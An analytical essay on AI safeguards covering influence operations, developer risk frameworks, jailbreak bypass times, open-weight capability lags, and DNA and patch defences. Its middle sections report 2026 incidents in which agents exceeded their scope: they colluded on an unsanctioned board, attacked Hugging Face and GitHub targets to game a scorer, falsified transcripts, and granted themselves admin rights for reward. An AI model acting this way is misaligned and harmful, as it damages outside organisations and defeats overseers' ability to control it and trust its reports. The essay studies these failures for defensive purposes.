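In the 2025 persuasion study, unmodified versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 argued for the political positions the researchers assigned. This doesn't show that the models would help with a covert campaign, because the researchers didn't ask them to invent people or hide a sponsor. Refusing to make ordinary political arguments would also have been a mistake in most settings.

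Google DeepMind has studied deliberate manipulation more directly. King reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. The researchers measured how often the models tried manipulative tactics and whether they changed people's minds or behaviour. Models used these tactics most when the researchers explicitly told them to. A developer whose models refused such instructions could therefore prevent some manipulation, though an operator could ask for a persuasive, fact-filled argument instead.

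Neither company's publication gives a refusal rate for this domain. OpenAI's framework lists its policies without figures, and King notes that the Google DeepMind studies did not test safeguards on the models' output. A useful test would compare requests for the same text, some from an open campaign and others that mention a plan to use fake accounts. If a model refused both kinds equally often, its refusals would not be distinguishing harmful from legitimate use. Developers would also need to test several subject areas, because King found that success at manipulation in one did not predict success in another.

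Labels and provenance marks show where a message came from without removing it. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition developing a standard for recording the origin and editing history of digital media. Such a record can help with a fabricated photograph, but text is harder to mark because someone can copy the words into a new post without the record.

In the measles example, readers need to know that one contractor controls 400 accounts, and even a perfect AI label would not show this. If the health agency and the contractor both used a model, both posts would carry the same label. Labels may not weaken the message much, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found no reduction in persuasion when readers knew that AI had written the text. Disclosure can still respect people's wish to know what they are talking to.

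### Detecting the network

A platform has better evidence than a classifier that reads one post. It can see when users created their accounts, where they log in and which accounts act together. Each sign may be weak, but several can add up. If each sign is L times as common in covert networks as among ordinary users, and the signs are independent, then after n of them

- Odds of a covert network = starting odds × Lⁿ

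Adding accounts makes the network more useful to the contractor but also easier for the platform to find. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that a group of accounts is a covert network start at 1 to 10,000, and each account shows one sign that is twice as common in covert networks. One account changes the odds to 1 to 5,000, ten to about 1 to 10, and twenty to about 105 to 1.

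In practice, the signs of a coordinated campaign are not fully independent, so several can appear together for an innocent reason. Members of a trade union, for example, may all post the same template message on the same evening without deceiving anyone. The platform therefore still needs evidence of concealment, such as one operator behind many false names. Repeated wording is one of the easier signs to detect, but a capable model can remove it by writing a different post for every account. As models improve, the text becomes less useful for telling deceptive campaigns from genuine ones, while login records and payment details may remain as informative as before.

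The developer may see the instruction to invent 400 parents, but it can't see where the posts appear. The platform sees the accounts but not the instruction. If they share information, they can identify networks that neither would recognise alone. OpenAI says it investigates influence operations that use its products, and developers publish some of the cases they find. Hackenburg and colleagues say covert operations now hold two-way conversations with the public, and their evidence includes a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

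Threat reports can show how an operation worked and how it was detected, but a list of detected operations can't show what share of all operations was caught. A developer that reports ten networks may have caught ten out of twelve or ten out of two hundred. To estimate the detection rate, it could hire people to set up harmless test networks without telling its investigators, then publish how many the investigators found and how long it took. It would also need to report how many honest groups the investigators flagged by mistake.

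Private conversations are a harder case. They offer the persuasive benefits of dialogue, but users can't compare what each of them is told, and an encrypted messaging service can't read the messages. If the operator uses a hosted model, the developer can read them and can fairly easily notice an instruction to persuade every user of a certain position. That instruction alone doesn't show that the use is harmful, since the Save the Children experiment also depended on one.

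An operator can also avoid the developer's monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own computer. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used a second model to choose the most persuasive replies from a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Many people could run a model of that size at home. The platform's safeguards would still work, because the operator needs accounts to reach people.

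Persuasion is therefore arguably the domain where harmful and legitimate uses are hardest to tell apart for a classifier that reads one message. But for a platform that can see hundreds of linked accounts, persuasion may be easier to judge than a penetration test, which can look exactly like an intrusion.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework treated persuasion as one of the severe risks that the company measured before it released a model. The April 2025 version removed it, after recent models had reached the "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI now tracks a capability under this framework only if the risk meets five criteria:

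- Someone can describe a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It did not go through them one by one, but emphasised its definition of severe harm. It also said that many of the problems needed systemic or societal solutions, and that it would continue to handle persuasion through its usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse.

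The stated reasons for the removal did not include the difficulty of making model safeguards work. The remark about societal solutions comes closest, but it concerns which tool to use. The fifth criterion does consider whether people can repair the harm, but it makes a risk more likely to qualify when they can't, which is the opposite of favouring tractable risks.

Outside readers interpreted the change differently. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a higher-level social and regulatory issue or include it in its other policies. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that many aspects of persuasion need a social response, but argued that OpenAI should still track the capability. He pointed to the first framework's highest threshold, a model that could convince almost anyone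 to act against their own interest.

Mowshowitz's objection is strong for a model of that kind, because the people responsible for a social response would themselves be vulnerable to its persuasion. The 2026 experiments don't show such a model. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group, and most of the average effect was gone within months. But the experiments do show that models have outperformed expert humans in one setting, which is a good reason for developers to keep measuring this capability even if they have no good way to restrict it.

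### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind made the opposite change five months later, in September 2025, when it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is a threshold that triggers a closer review and extra safeguards. This one covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google representative said that the company was tracking this capability and had developed new tests, some with human participants.

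Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The framework does cite tractability, but only as a reason for its choice of protection. The company argues that manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other risks and that social defences against it are viable. Both points count against securing the model's weights in ways that would greatly slow innovation.

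Despite this reasoning, the framework recommends the same security level for models that reach its thresholds in manipulation, cyber security and weapons of mass destruction. It also lists the same possible safeguards for released models in all three areas, such as account moderation and user verification. It doesn't explain how user verification would distinguish an honest campaign from a deceptive one.

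The two companies' positions have since moved somewhat closer. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation among its key risk categories, alongside cyber security, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to explain how the company meets legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Regulation appears to have brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal risk assessment without restoring it to the list of tracked capabilities.

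That list may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but the reason was GPT-6 Astra's progress towards a critical level in cyber security.

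## AI agents that go beyond their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during an internal test of how well some of the company's models could write exploits. Nobody had asked for the attack, so verifying users would not have prevented it.

A safeguard against agents that go beyond their instructions has to distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and the same command can be authorised in one context but not in another.

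### One command and two servers

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to check a test server for outdated software. The agent scans the server to see what programs are running. The next address on the network belongs to the company's payroll server, and the agent scans that too, using the same command with one digit changed.

The engineer wanted the first scan, but the second might slow the payroll system on payday. Both scans would look routine from the commands alone, so a classifier also needs information about what the engineer allowed.

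| Action | Instruction names only the test server | Instruction says "check our servers" |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the test server | Inside scope | Inside scope |
| Scan the payroll server | Outside | Probably inside |
| Log in to the payroll server with a password found on the test server | Outside | Unclear |
| Scan another company's server | Outside | Outside |

A simple program could check the first instruction by comparing each address with a list, but monitoring the second requires guessing what the engineer would have agreed to.

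Real instructions often state some limits and leave others unclear. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the prompt named the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. According to OpenAI, the prompt didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet, which AISI had made available to them.

### Monitoring, permissions and training

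For agents, action monitoring replaces the refusal classifier. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* explains that the monitor looks for signs that the agent has gone beyond the user's instructions, such as destructive changes nobody requested. The monitor can then pause or end the task. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model checks commands that need special permissions before they run.

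False positives are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots because they add up over a long task. If a monitor stops one in 1,000 legitimate actions and its errors are independent, a task with 20 actions has about a 2% chance of being interrupted, while a task with 400 actions has a 33% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). OpenAI warns that its monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task started through the API stops.

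Limits on the agent's permissions and network take the place of access control. They restrict what the agent's account can do, whoever the user is. In the example, a firewall that let the agent reach only the test server would block the second scan even if the monitor missed it.

These limits make agents less useful, because many tasks require software or documents from elsewhere. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI is now restricting its research systems to a small set of approved destinations, and its riskiest work can reach the internet only through a controlled cache.

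Badly chosen limits can encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In May, an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get access by attacking one of the few services it could reach. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more when the tools they expected were missing. A developer who cuts off an agent's network access therefore needs to check that the agent can still do its task.

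Data filtering has no direct counterpart for this risk, so developers instead try to train models to stay within their instructions even when they could go beyond them. OpenAI plans to add more text about unauthorised access early in training and to penalise unauthorised access later, when it rewards models for completing tasks. It also plans to filter out machine-written training text that could encourage misaligned behaviour, which is the closest equivalent to data filtering.

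Rewards during training can teach agents to go beyond their instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, although the website offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. Discouraging this behaviour could also teach agents to give up early and finish fewer legitimate tasks, and users value agents that keep trying when the obvious method fails.

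### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of the activity.

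The research organisation METR sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

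Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents worked together on ways to trick the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, which it did not do as far as METR knows.

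Anthropic disclosed later in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during the company's own cyber tests. It has since counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the simulation to the open internet. Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged. It found no other case as severe.

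AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of them agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

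### Failures of configuration and failures of the model

The people who set up these tests made mistakes in all three cases. Anthropic's partner left a connection open. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared service that let them find each other. AISI allowed internet access without monitoring the runs as they happened, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules.

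The programmer Simon Willison considers AISI's incident unsurprising. He points out that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access. This explains how the agents could reach real targets, but not why some models attacked them much more often than others.

AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. The difference is large, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. The faulty prompts may also have affected some models more than others.

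Later experiments provide better evidence because they changed one thing at a time. Anthropic restarted the GitHub run from a particular point with different models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, against 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is not the rate to expect in a new task, since the replays started partway through a run that had ended in an attack. But all four models faced similar conditions, which suggests that the gap comes from the model itself.

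AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real person only because it mistook them for part of the simulation. It gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often said yes and then attacked anyway. In its reasoning, the model often wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. Clearer information about the target therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the attack.

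OpenAI changed the configuration instead of the model. With the instructions and software that Codex uses in production, its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its level in the simpler research set-up. So configuration can greatly affect behaviour, though it doesn't explain the differences between models.

Correcting a configuration is usually quicker than retraining a model, but new mistakes keep appearing. AISI turned off internet access for its Zero Energy test, a simulated company network that it reported on in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how a misconfiguration still gave the models more access inside the network than AISI had intended. Training a model to stay in scope even when it is given too much access by mistake adds protection that correcting settings can't provide.

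### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have prevented the breach?

On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed, based on retrospective tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. In its technical report, published six days earlier, OpenAI had claimed only that the safeguards would have detected it.

OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but this is little evidence that classifiers can detect agents going beyond their instructions. The agents' assigned task was to write exploits, which the classifiers exist to block, so the classifiers would have stopped the test at the start, whether or not any agent attacked an outside company. OpenAI had switched them off to measure how well the models could write exploits.

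The results for Codex's instructions and auto-review are more relevant. OpenAI says auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. An attack like this needs many steps to succeed, so blocking most of them would probably have stopped most agents. But hundreds of agents were sharing what they found, so an agent that got through could have helped the rest. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and METR's investigation didn't cover them.

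Detecting an attack also isn't enough if nobody stops it. On 27 June, a security tool had alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the same kind of test and found that agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

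OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This will sometimes stop a harmless experiment, but work no longer continues by default when staff are unsure.

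Monitoring also depends on an accurate record of what the agent did. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements could be true if METR and OpenAI examined different records, and an outside check of the logs would settle whether they are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes of an incident.

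OpenAI's claim would plausibly hold for this attack if the safeguards had been on. That is somewhat reassuring for customers, whose agents normally run with safeguards. It is less reassuring for tests of dangerous capabilities, where developers deliberately turn some safeguards off and have to rely more on isolation and a quick human response.

### Whether newer models stay in scope

OpenAI says that Astra respects restrictions much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested Astra before its release and found the opposite for one kind of attack.

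| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident: tried to attack surrounding systems | 56% of tests | None |
| OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks: flags for more serious misbehaviour | Baseline | About half as many |
| AISI's simulation: completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

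A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people will install. AISI ran the test entirely in simulation and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers. GPT-5.5, an older model, completed no attacks. Completion rates reflect skill as well as willingness, because a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

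AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) also reports that Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, so asking for permission is a useful safeguard only if a person answers.

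The results may differ because OpenAI's 56% test looked for a kind of misbehaviour the company already knew about. The test used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and checked whether the model would attack nearby systems instead of solving the tasks. AISI also drew on earlier incidents but used a different kind of attack. Success in OpenAI's test evidently didn't carry over to AISI's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI's result is also limited, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

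Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out simulated sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions. Still, they suggest that developers can't rely on chain-of-thought monitoring alone.

Network limits face a similar problem, because they consist of software that may have flaws. The Zero Energy test required models to take administrative control of part of a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). These results show that isolation strong enough to contain GPT-5.6 Sol may not contain its successors. They don't show that either newer model could escape from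 a closely watched system, because AISI had turned off some protections and had no security team responding. As autonomous agents become more capable, the written limits on their actions may stay as clear as before but become harder to enforce.

### Pausing training

A pause stops all of an agent's actions, so no one has to judge which ones are in scope. It is the least selective safeguard, and it makes most sense when a developer doesn't trust the narrower ones.

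OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, while it tightened network controls and expanded monitoring. In August, it also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the research model and found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more as the run went on, and that some of this probing had earned rewards. More training under the same conditions could have strengthened the behaviour, which was a good reason to stop training as well as testing.

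OpenAI held back its larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. The delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage in competing to release better models, and it postponed benefits for users who would never have been affected by a runaway test.

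In late September, after more incidents involving its agents, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It is unclear whether all of that training has resumed. OpenAI has since made GPT-6.2 Astra available to some approved customers, so work on that model evidently went ahead, but the company may have done much of the training before the pause.

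The value of a pause depends on what has to change before it ends. OpenAI set its own conditions in August and decided for itself when it had met them. An outside evaluator could make the decision more credible by repeating the failed tests and running new ones that the developer hadn't seen.

### Requests to help build AI

Anthropic also uses Fable 5's fallback for requests about frontier AI development. This is a safeguard against automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building more capable models. Even if an agent doing such research follows its instructions exactly, the resulting models could improve faster than people can test them, and monitors and network limits designed for one model could then be too weak for the next.

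Harmful and legitimate requests are hard to tell apart here too. A student training a small model to sort medical images and a company training a frontier model may need the same fix to the same code. The main difference is how much computing power they use, which they need not mention when they ask for help. People could avoid a narrow rule by leaving out the scale of their project, while a broad rule would hinder much ordinary machine learning.

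A developer can also run its own models for research without the fallback in its public product, so limits on that work have to come from the developer's internal rules or from outside oversight.

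## What protection remains when safeguards fail or are absent

Refusal classifiers, account checks and action monitors work only while the developer controls the model. An attacker can get past them with a jailbreak, or wait until someone releases an open-weight model that is capable enough for the attack. People then depend on whatever protection exists outside the model.

The dispute over priority is largely about how soon safeguards will fail. It makes sense to keep spending on safeguards in biology if they hold for years, but if they hold for six months, what people do in that time matters at least as much.

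### How long experts need to break a safeguard

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system. For another, released six months later, they needed over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the improvement was uneven. AISI often found models much easier to jailbreak for harmful requests outside biology, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Its experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

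AISI suggests that subjects with fewer harmless applications may be easier to defend without blocking useful work. This is consistent with the idea that harmful work is easier to separate from harmless work in biology than in cyber security. But some developers also add monitoring models for biology alone, so the difference partly reflects where they have put their effort. More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on graduate-level science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097).

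A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to bypass won't stop a state weapons programme, though it may well stop a novice. We can't use those hours to work out how many months the protection will last, because the developer of a closed model can fix the weakness and ban the account, which forces the attacker to start again. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

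### How far open-weight models lag

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with an index that combines many tests of general capability.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that two Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a model five months older on the short tasks but did worse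 on the network. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

These estimates predate Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before their post. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, since Barry uses an index of many cyber tests while Fasano and colleagues emphasise one ability, building complete exploits without human help. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so their comparison deserves some caution. In their simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards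 64–100% of the time.

The lag also varies between subjects. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. By that measure, it lagged less in cyber security than overall. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the opposite. Its *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

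| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 months on average |
| General capability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best available | About 7 months |

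None of these figures is for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. An open model's developer may have filtered virology out of the training data but kept the programming data. Models can also improve at programming more easily through practice, because a computer can check whether a program works, whereas checking many biological predictions requires an experiment. The biological lag could be longer than the cyber lag for these reasons, or shorter if a developer trains heavily on scientific papers.

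Researchers could compare the biological capabilities of open and closed models by removing their refusals and giving them the same unpublished questions on planning and troubleshooting experiments. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable US models, but that finding doesn't show how good its answers are.

### What a delay of six months is worth

Suppose safeguards keep a new capability away from attackers for six months. Defenders need F months of work to make it harmless, and they complete U months of that work before attackers get it. Then

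- Months of exposure = F − U

The figures below are invented.

| Defender | Work needed (F) | Work done during the delay (U) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company that starts at once | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| Hospital group that starts at once | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| The same group, starting five months late | 18 months | 1 month | 17 months |
| The same group with no staff to spare | 18 months | None | 18 months |

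In the last row, the safeguard only postpones the 18 dangerous months. This may still help a little, for example if someone invents a cheaper defence in the meantime. The second row shows that defenders can benefit even if they don't finish in time. The hospital group avoids six months of exposure, more than the software company does, although the company ends up fully protected.

Toner's adaptation buffer, a term AISI also uses, is valuable for the same reason. But the measured lag between open and closed models is an upper limit on U if defenders start when the closed model appears. They may start earlier if they can forecast the capability, or much later because they have to get access to the model, find the money and change systems that other people are using.

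### Laboratory work and DNA orders

Even with perfect instructions, a person needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps with practical skill. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

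Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI helped people finish, but it doesn't rule out that AI nearly doubled their chances. The low success rate in both groups is more informative, because it shows that most novices couldn't complete the practical work with or without AI.

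AI seems to help novices more with writing plans than with carrying them out. In AISI's research, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8–7.9). AISI also reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more did better, but this may be because more determined participants used it more.

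The trial also leaves out trained teams with laboratories, who already have the skills the novices lacked. These were the attackers who worried Anthropic most when it released Fable 5. The trial used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. Repeating it with current models, and running a second trial with trained biologists, would give a much better measure of how much protection the physical work still offers.

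DNA-synthesis screening is another barrier. Researchers often order DNA from companies that make it. Before filling an order, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. The company has better evidence than a refusal classifier because it sees the actual sequence and a delivery address. Screening can also stop an attacker who used an open-weight model, or no model at all.

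Screening orders for dangerous sequences works only if nearly every supplier takes part. Suppose nine suppliers in ten screen their orders and always recognise a dangerous one. They would stop 90% of attackers who chose a supplier at random, but hardly any who knew which supplier didn't screen. The share of the market that screens can therefore overstate the protection. A more useful measure would be the share of harmless test orders, designed to look suspicious, that at least one supplier fills. Screening may also miss a new sequence that a biological design tool has made to work like a dangerous one without resembling it. It also can't stop someone who already has a sample.

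Six months is enough for a supplier to install screening software, and perhaps for a government to start enforcing a rule it has already written. It is far too little time to build vaccine factories or improve the ventilation of public buildings. If such work took five years, a six-month head start would cut the period of exposure by only a tenth. Even that could save many lives by slightly reducing the chance of a pandemic.

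### Patching against exploits

Cyber security has the clearest evidence that defenders can use a delay. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to the model and to better ways of steering models and filtering their results. The count doesn't show how many of the bugs attackers would have found.

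A fix protects people only after they install it, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw. Open-source projects such as Firefox often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, an interval called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox during that gap. They gave the model only information that was public when each version came out.

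The model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took under two days, and the fastest took 12 hours. The $1,000 figure is somewhat misleading because the team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw that Mozilla has since fixed, so later attacks should be harder.

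Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public a week before the update, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days to use it. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove most of that window.

It would not help people who install updates late, though. Attackers can study the update itself, even when the source code is secret. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, and the model built complete exploits for eight. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users are slow to update.

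How well defenders can use six months therefore depends on who has to act. A browser maker can write a fix once and send it to millions of people automatically. A hospital may have to test each update against its medical equipment and find a time when it can switch systems off. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI director Henry Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue argues in the same article that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. His argument is stronger for widely used software than for a hospital's old and unusual equipment.

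Access restrictions can also prevent defenders from using the delay that the restrictions create. The think tank ORF Middle East points out that those who choose the few hundred organisations approved to use the most capable American models can't predict who will be attacked next. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's access, but an organisation with its own software gets little from it and may have to rely on an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July.

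Defenders' capacity is limited as well. In October 2026 there was a wave of reports of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, since more people are now trying to fix the internet's software. That is plausible, because a rise in reported flaws can mean defenders are finding them first. But each report gives thousands of organisations another update to install, and those with the fewest staff will probably install it last.

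### Platforms and competing messages

Delaying access to a persuasive model achieves less, because attackers can already run small open-weight models at home instead. Restricting the strongest closed models would protect people only from whatever extra persuasiveness those models have.

Social media platforms can change their detection systems at any time, without waiting for millions of users to install anything. In that respect they could make better use of a six-month delay than a hospital could. But they could start collecting the account records that expose covert networks without knowing what the next model will do, so a delay helps them only if they would otherwise be too slow.

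Similarly, rules that require campaigns to disclose who paid for a message give investigators a reason to look at payments as well as text. Honest campaigns will mostly comply but covert ones won't, so disclosure rules protect people only if someone finds and punishes those who hide their funding.

Competing messages provide protection that has no close equivalent in biology. If a chatbot persuades people to oppose a new hospital, its supporters can use a similar chatbot to argue the other side. The effects may partly cancel out for people who hear both. This works less well in a local election where one side has no money, or in private conversations that opponents can't see and so can't answer.

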